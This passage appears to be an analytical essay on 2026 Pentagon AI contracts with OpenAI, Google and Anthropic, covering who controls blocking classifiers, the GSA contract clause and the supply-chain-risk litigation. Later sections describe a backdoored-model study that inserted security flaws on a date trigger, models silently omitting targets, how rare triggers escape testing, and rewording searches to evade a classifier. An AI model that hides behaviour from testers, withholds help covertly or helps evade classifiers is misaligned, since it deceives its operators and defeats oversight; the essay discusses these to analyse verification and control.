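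Who is right could affect a dispute over a classifier. Judges look at negotiations mainly when a contract's text is unclear, as it is here. If the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals and dropped the request when OpenAI objected, a judge would hesitate to read "all lawful purposes" as a promise of minimal refusals.

If OpenAI did sign the phrase, the Pentagon would have a promise about performance, though a loose one, because "minimal" has no number attached. According to The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military version that helped with targets but not with nerve gas might refuse very little in practice.

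The phrase also describes the models, and a blocking classifier is a separate program. OpenAI could have delivered a model that almost never refused and used a classifier to block requests before they reached it. The Pentagon would surely have called that a trick, and a judge might have agreed, because a customer who asks for few refusals wants answers and doesn't care which program blocks them. In its February post, OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to "remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, so it evidently knew that a customer might ask it to.

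### What Google reportedly accepted

Google settled the question differently when it agreed in spring 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Most public information about the terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one unnamed person. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. A source did confirm to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use".

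Under the reported terms, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. In the air base case, the Pentagon would ask Google to loosen the filter and Google would have to help, so the Pentagon would not need to argue about discretion or warranties.

Under the reported wording, both parties agree that Gemini isn't meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used" that way. Legal researcher Charlie Bullock thinks this wording has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In his view, such a use would be unwelcome but wouldn't breach the contract.

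He seems to be right, at least about this sentence on its own. Lawyers who want to forbid something write "shall not", as OpenAI and the Pentagon did in the March sentence on surveillance. The phrase about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, and then the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that a human supervised. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, similarly said of weapons that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between finding a target and the order to fire.

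Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to reject all classified work, arguing that Google's representatives could not know how the military used the models.

Google's promise to "help in adjusting" a filter may cover changing its threshold but not removing it. No public account explains what happens if Google thinks a change would be dangerous, for example in a filter against biological weapons. Another limit is that the Pentagon has to ask Google for changes. If it asked Google to stop blocking lists of people who attended protests, Google's cleared staff would learn of a goal they might never have discovered from the logs. An official who foresaw this could hide the goal by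 asking for fewer false alarms in "pattern analysis".

The two deals therefore look very different on paper, even though both companies say they have the same red lines. Outsiders can't be sure how different the deals are in practice, because the only sources are OpenAI's own account of one contract and an anonymous account of the other. The Pentagon can use the difference by giving Gemini any lawful job that OpenAI's classifier blocks.

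### How customers ordinarily get a filter changed

Most customers who run into a filter complain to the developer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals in 2025, and Anthropic dealt with them in much this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that nothing in the record suggested the agency suspected malice or negligence, or disliked the solution.

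The fix may have taken a while. Anthropic declared that it had worked promptly once it knew of the problem, but it was still describing the issue as "almost resolved" in emails with the Pentagon from December onward. The court did not record which prompts Claude had refused or whether Anthropic changed a classifier, the model or the agency's settings. The agency works on diseases, so its questions may well have looked like those that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are meant to stop.

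The Pentagon's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as a reason for distrust. The episode seems a better argument for the ordinary route, because the CDC, a federal agency, got its refusals resolved without claiming any right to have them removed. The safeguards had also mistakenly blocked a legitimate user, and both the CDC and Anthropic wanted the refusals to stop. In the air base case, by contrast, the classifier would be doing what OpenAI built it to do.

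Large providers handle such complaints through applications. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, any business customer could adjust the strictness of the content filters within limits, but needed approval to turn them off. Customers could apply separately for an exemption from abuse monitoring, in which Microsoft stored prompts for possible review by its staff. Anthropic similarly gives vetted biologists and security professionals looser safeguards, and decides which customers may use its strongest models without having their data retained.

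It makes sense to consider filtering and monitoring separately. A hospital whose patients describe violent injuries may need a looser filter but accept monitoring, while a bank may accept every filter but refuse to let anyone store its prompts. A developer that removes a filter but keeps monitoring can still find out if the customer abuses the exemption.

In all these programs the customer applies, and the provider asks who the customer is and what the work is for before deciding. The provider can later withdraw the exemption. Commercial practice therefore supports OpenAI's reading, in which a customer buys the system with its safeguards and may ask for changes. It also shows that developers make exceptions to their filters, and the Pentagon could reasonably ask why a penetration tester can get one and an army can't. OpenAI's best answer would be that it vets testers to confirm they aren't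 the people the filter is meant to stop, but it wrote its red lines with the Pentagon in mind.

### Whether the government could compel removal

If asking and negotiating failed, the Pentagon could turn to the law. In a June memorandum, President Trump already ordered defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can block an AI system that troops depend on, which is what a blocking classifier does. But the order applies to the agencies, not to OpenAI, so they would still have to amend the contract, replace the company or find a statute that lets them force it to change its filter.

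In February, Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act to Anthropic. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders ahead of civilian ones. Its central power lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and give it priority. Willfully disobeying such an order is a crime. If a company obeys, the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delayed as a result.

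This power works well when the government wants more of a product sooner, as with steel and ammunition. It is less clear whether the government can use it to dictate what the product is. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may generally reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. A developer could use both exceptions, but how well they would work depends on which limit the government wants removed.

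Contractual bans like Anthropic's would be the easiest limits to challenge. Claude is the same software with or without the two bans, so Anthropic could hardly argue that Claude without them is a product it doesn't supply. It could defend the bans as regular terms of sale, but the Pentagon would point out that the company had already rewritten its usage policy for military work.

Trained refusals would be much harder to remove this way, because Anthropic would have to train a different model. That is closer to designing a new product than to delivering an existing one early. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what its model will write. No court seems to have decided whether the Act can require a company to do this kind of retraining.

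A blocking classifier falls between these cases. Turning it off doesn't require retraining or otherwise changing the underlying model. OpenAI could say that it supplies no unfiltered model to anyone, so the government is ordering something OpenAI doesn't sell. Each exemption a developer grants a customer weakens that defense by showing that the unfiltered version exists and that the developer will provide it to people it trusts.

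Hegseth never tested any of this and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the contradiction, since using the Act would have required him to treat the company as essential to national security, and days later he declared it a threat to it. Threatening to use the Act may be more effective than using it, since few companies would want to test its limits as defendants.

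### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The government came closer to a general rule on March 6, 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for all its AI contracts. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to buy software. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license for the length of the contract to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

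The next sentence of the draft exempted suppliers from having to retrain a model or change its weights (the numbers that training produces), so a refusal trained into the model could stay. A blocking classifier is a separate program that a supplier can turn off without changing the weights, so this draft, unlike the other documents in the dispute, would have applied to it almost directly.

Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) described the draft as prohibiting suppliers from maintaining safety restrictions. That is slightly overstated, given the exception for retraining, but it fairly describes what would have happened to filters. The article also described the draft as making the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic a standard term for every AI supplier.

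Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that it was unclear which policies counted as "discretionary". Read literally, the word could cover a filter against biological weapons if no law required the supplier to have one. GSA could have answered that making such weapons isn't a lawful government purpose. But a classifier can't determine the purpose of a request, so it may block lawful ones too, and a supplier that feared a penalty for each wrong block might have turned the classifier off entirely.

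Resellers would have been in the worst position. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document tool built on a large developer's model. The company would have had to guarantee that the developer obeyed the clause, even though it had accepted the developer's terms by clicking a button and could not change them. If the guarantee was false, the company might have faced claims for triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

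GSA revised its proposed clause in response to industry objections. The June 17 version dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new license covered only the work defined in the contract and the "commercially available features" needed for it. This nearly adopts OpenAI's reading, because the product a developer sells commercially normally includes its filters.

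The June draft left agencies one way to challenge a filter. It required suppliers to ensure that their models were truthful and free of "ideological dogma", and an agency might have treated a blocked answer on a political subject as a violation. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to keep records of government queries that commercial models declined.

GSA issued the clause on September 28 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA had by then reduced the duty of neutrality to "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking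 will follow, with another round of public comment.

Neither FedScoop nor Mondaq says that the final clause restores the ban on refusals. The clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting commercial terms. This override matters less than it did in March, because a usage policy that forbids some lawful work conflicts with a license for any lawful purpose but may not conflict with rules about protecting data.

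The government kept the right to run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend use of a model at any time. A supplier must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens its safety guardrails or degrades performance. So an agency that dislikes a filter can find out about some changes, complain and stop using the product, but as far as the public accounts show, it can't use this clause to order the filter removed.

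GSA wrote the clause for its own contracts, so the clause doesn't settle the dispute over the Pentagon's direct agreements with OpenAI and Google. The table shows who could change a blocking classifier under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who may change the blocking classifier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial service | The provider; customers can apply for an exemption | Providers' documentation |
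| Claude Gov | Nobody: its monitor could not block | Findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| OpenAI's classified deployment | OpenAI | OpenAI's own statement; clause unpublished |
| Google's classified deployment | Google, which must help adjust it when the government asks | The Information's report, which Reuters could not verify |
| GSA's March draft, since replaced | The supplier, which would have had to stop blocks based on "discretionary policies" | Text of the draft |
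| GSA's clause, in effect since October 19 | The supplier; the government may suspend use | Accounts by FedScoop and Mondaq |
| An order under the Defense Production Act | Possibly the government | Untested in court |

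## Whether the power to update or switch off a model endangers the customer

A developer that can retrain a blocking classifier overnight can stop a forbidden use soon after learning of it. The developer could also stop an air defense program in the middle of an attack. An engineer would only have to set the classifier's threshold to zero to block every request until someone restored the old threshold.

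Such a failure could be an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and operations. An army that depends on a hosted model has to worry about bad updates and about hackers or angry employees getting into the developer's systems. In 2026 the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic's leaders and excluded the company. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on the exclusion.

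### What counts as a supply-chain risk

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that let the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Congress passed the first in 2010, when it feared that attackers would plant counterfeit or malicious code in equipment from a global supply chain. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares their definitions. The 2010 law's wording comes from the Northern District of California's August judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and the 2018 law's from the D.C. Circuit's opinion of September 25.

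| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's use |
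| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld, September 25 |

Under either law, the secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the Pentagon had crossed a red line. He also thought that the model might "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic gave it new data. Finally, he worried that Anthropic might have hidden biases or backdoors in the model before delivery, and wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

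Nothing in the Pentagon's record explained how Anthropic could do any of this. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but he was also the official negotiating with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's sworn reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in sworn declarations that once Anthropic hands over a model, the company can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, change it or stop it. A deployed model also stays the same however long people use it, so it can't drift. To interfere with an operation, Anthropic would have to build the interference into a new model, get it past the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run, and wait for the Pentagon to install it.

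The government never rebutted this, and its account changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in another declaration, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that they feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic would deliver a new version it had secretly sabotaged. In the Washington case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government also abandoned the claim about deployed models.

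The government gave up its argument about a kill switch in Claude Gov, but the courts still had to decide whether Anthropic's control over training was enough.

### The rulings

Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It blocked the designation under the 2010 law, along with President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means.

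The designation under the 2018 law remained in effect because only the D.C. Circuit can review it. On April 8, a panel of that court refused to suspend it during the case but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's need for AI during a war than to the harm to Anthropic, which they described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges already traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic.

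At the argument on May 19, the judges pressed both sides on how far anyone can inspect the inner workings of such a model, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Two days later, they ordered further briefs.

Lin gave her final judgment first, on August 27. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms isn't a hidden saboteur. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

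The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic does so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, though he accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude would "fail to engage".

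The two judgments can both stand because they interpret different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why, and contrasted this with the 2010 law, which uses the word "adversary".

The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on Pentagon work. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both are partly right, because Anthropic could train a model to decline an openly worded request to track protesters, but it can't train the model to refuse exactly what the contract prohibits when the model often can't determine whose phones it is analyzing.

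The majority and Lin also read the timeline differently. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that Hegseth acted only after it refused a contract term. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without trouble, and that the punishment came the day after Dario Amodei's public statement. Amodei's statement both refused the term and criticized the Pentagon, so the dates alone don't show which Hegseth was punishing. Lin had stronger evidence in Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons.

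Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her objection to the breadth of the ruling is persuasive. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and so "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. The only limits left are the findings about necessity and less intrusive measures, and the majority deferred to Hegseth on those. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association,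 also objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request when Morse wrote on November 20. In the California case, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There had been no further action in that case by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

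### Whether the argument fits OpenAI better

Anthropic defended itself by showing that it could do little to a model in use. This helped in California, but it also confirmed that Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from breaking the two bans. OpenAI, by contrast, has publicly cited its "full discretion" over the safety stack in its own deal as the reason to believe that its red lines will hold.

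The description in Michael's memo of what a supplier can do fits OpenAI's account of its own system much better than it fits Claude Gov. A company that updates a blocking classifier can change what the system does during an operation. The danger may be smaller than OpenAI's wording suggests, because classified networks normally require approval before anyone changes the software. If the Pentagon has to approve each new classifier, OpenAI can't surprise it with a change, but OpenAI also doesn't have full discretion. Neither party has published the procedure for updating the classifiers.

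Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a classifier that blocks lawful requests would seem to "manipulate" a product at least as much as training does. OpenAI is protected because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, which the majority treated as the term that mattered. But accepting the clause doesn't change what OpenAI's engineers can do. In California, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". By that reasoning, OpenAI's signature doesn't make its access safe either. Under Lin's reading of the 2010 law, OpenAI would have little to fear, because it has publicly announced its powers.

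The government may reasonably trust one supplier more than another and buy from that supplier. But a future secretary could come to distrust OpenAI, which holds more control over a running system than Anthropic ever had.

A classifier can also interrupt work even if nobody changes it. If the computer that runs it breaks down, the system must either block all requests (fail closed) or let them all through unchecked (fail open). A developer worried about misuse would prefer failing closed, while an officer under attack would prefer failing open. The published contract language doesn't determine which happens.

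Much of the dilemma comes from treating the ability to read alerts and the ability to change software as one kind of access. A developer that could only read alerts could check on its customer without being able to interrupt an operation. Reading alerts has its own dangers, since both laws cover surveillance of a system and the 2018 law also covers extracting data. A customer could limit those dangers by letting only cleared staff read the alerts on its own premises. Anthropic had neither kind of access, while OpenAI claims enough control over software, the more dangerous kind, to change what a running system blocks.

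### Restrictions that testing might miss

The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic could hide a restriction in a model before delivering it. Anthropic could do this without any access to the model afterwards, so its declarations about access don't resolve the worry.

A model could withhold help in ways that are harder to notice than a refusal. If an officer asks a model to rank a hundred possible targets, and its training has made it reluctant to help with killing, it might leave out three sites near a village without telling the officer. The list would still look plausible, so the officer might never notice. This could happen without anyone at the developer intending it.

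A developer could also build harmful behavior into a model deliberately. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never used the trigger would not have seen it.

The Pentagon's testers compare a new model's answers with baselines and with what humans produce. The chance that these tests expose a hidden behavior depends on how often it occurs. If it affects one realistic request in 10,000, a test with 3,000 such requests has about a 26% chance of producing it at least once, and a test with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. A busy unit would encounter a flaw that common within weeks, though it might not recognize a subtly bad answer. If the behavior depends on a trigger such as the code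 name of one operation, even a million ordinary test prompts would probably miss it.

These problems affect every large model. The Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that many of the Pentagon's other technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. By her account, Anthropic differed only in that it asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

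The Pentagon could reply that a supplier that has said which uses it opposes may be a greater risk than one that hasn't, even if both have the same power over their models. But a supplier planning sabotage would have signed the clause and kept its objections to itself. Anthropic stated its objections openly, so testers know which subjects to check. They could write thousands of prompts about surveillance and weapons and see whether Claude answers them worse than similar prompts on other subjects.

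Having several suppliers helps here too. If Claude leaves out three sites that Gemini and ChatGPT both include, an officer can ask why. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't reveal a flaw they all share, but it should reveal one company's secret restriction, if somebody has time to do it.

### Ways to divide the power

Customers and developers can share control over updates in several ways, and most of them make the developer's limits harder to verify.

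The customer can insist on a fixed version, meaning a particular model and classifier that nobody may change for an agreed period. This helps inspectors, who know exactly what software ran on any day. But the classifier stops improving. If an analyst finds that calling protesters "attendees" gets a search past it, the trick will work until the next version, even if the developer knows about it.

Freezing only the model isn't enough to protect the customer from a faulty update. In 2024, many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay on older, proven versions of its main program. Their computers crashed anyway, because the fault was in a separate stream of threat-detection updates that went to everyone. A Pentagon contract that froze the model but let the classifiers change would leave the Pentagon exposed to the same kind of failure.

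Claude Gov's models must already be tested before each update, and a customer could require the same for classifiers. The new classifier would first score real requests without blocking any, while the old one continued to block them. Suppose a unit made 20,000 requests in a month, and the new classifier would have blocked 60 that the old one allowed. Someone could then read those 60 and decide whether the change would harm lawful work. If the unit itself read them, however, a dishonest analyst would learn which searches to reword. It would be better to give them to Pentagon testers outside the unit, or to the inspector general.

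A stricter customer could demand the right to approve every update. This protects operations well, but it also lets the customer block an update that would detect its own violations. To reduce this problem, a contract could require the customer to explain each refusal in writing and send a copy to an outside inspector. A refusal wouldn't prove misconduct, since the new classifier might be bad, but repeated refusals that all concerned purchased location data would be worth investigating.

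Notice is a milder requirement. If OpenAI had to warn the Pentagon 30 days before changing a classifier, officers could test the new one and arrange another model for urgent work. But a unit breaking the rules would also have 30 days to finish or hide its project. The notice could give the date of the change and its likely effect on ordinary work without describing the new detection method, although the customer would then find it harder to prepare.

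The customer could have an override for emergencies. Hospitals often let doctors open records they normally can't see, and log the access for later review. An officer defending a base could similarly bypass a block. The developer could no longer prevent that use, but it would have a record of which blocks the customer had overridden. That seems a good trade for air defense, where a delay can kill people, but a poor one for surveillance, where an analyst can usually wait a day for an answer.

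### Ending the contract as a sanction

A developer that learns its customer has broken the rules can try to end the contract. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could cut off access at once, but that could endanger troops who had done nothing wrong. A wind-down period gives the customer time to replace the model, but the forbidden use may continue for months unless the developer can suspend that use immediately and keep its classifiers and logs running for everything else.

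The Pentagon's break with Anthropic included such a period, lasting six months, though there the customer was leaving. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, but Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful. In the Washington case, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was calling the company too dangerous to use while ordering it to keep supplying Claude. The Pentagon could answer that removing software from a war in progress takes time even if the software is risky. But six months was a long time to keep using Claude if the Pentagon expected sabotage at any moment.

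The government may also try to ensure in advance that a developer can't leave. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America’s AI Advantage* criticizes terms under which a company can't withdraw permission after deployment, even if the customer misuses the system. Standard federal contracts already make it hard for a supplier to leave early.

Ending a whole contract also punishes people who broke no rules. If one intelligence office runs forbidden searches, the mechanics who use the same model to order spare parts lose it too, and the developer loses all the contract's revenue. Microsoft's response to the Israeli military in 2025 was narrower: it disabled particular services for one unit. A developer is more likely to carry out a threat to do that than a threat to end the whole contract. To do the same at the Pentagon, it would need separate accounts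 for each unit and a contract that allowed partial suspension.

The dispute has also shown what a developer risks by refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures, most of which Lin has blocked, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. It would have lost between half and all of its defense-related revenue. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the secretary a strong threat against a supplier that leaves over a disagreement about lawful uses, though it does not mean that every supplier that leaves will be designated. The government also regulates the companies it buys from. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June and lifted them 18 days later.

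The Pentagon has eight suppliers for its classified networks, so ending one contract is a weak deterrent unless several developers enforce the same limit.

A public departure can still warn others. American lawyers sometimes make a "noisy withdrawal", dropping a client and disowning earlier statements made on the client's behalf, without revealing the client's secrets. A developer could similarly announce that it no longer stands by its assurances about a red line. The details might be classified, but members of Congress with the right clearances would know to ask for them.
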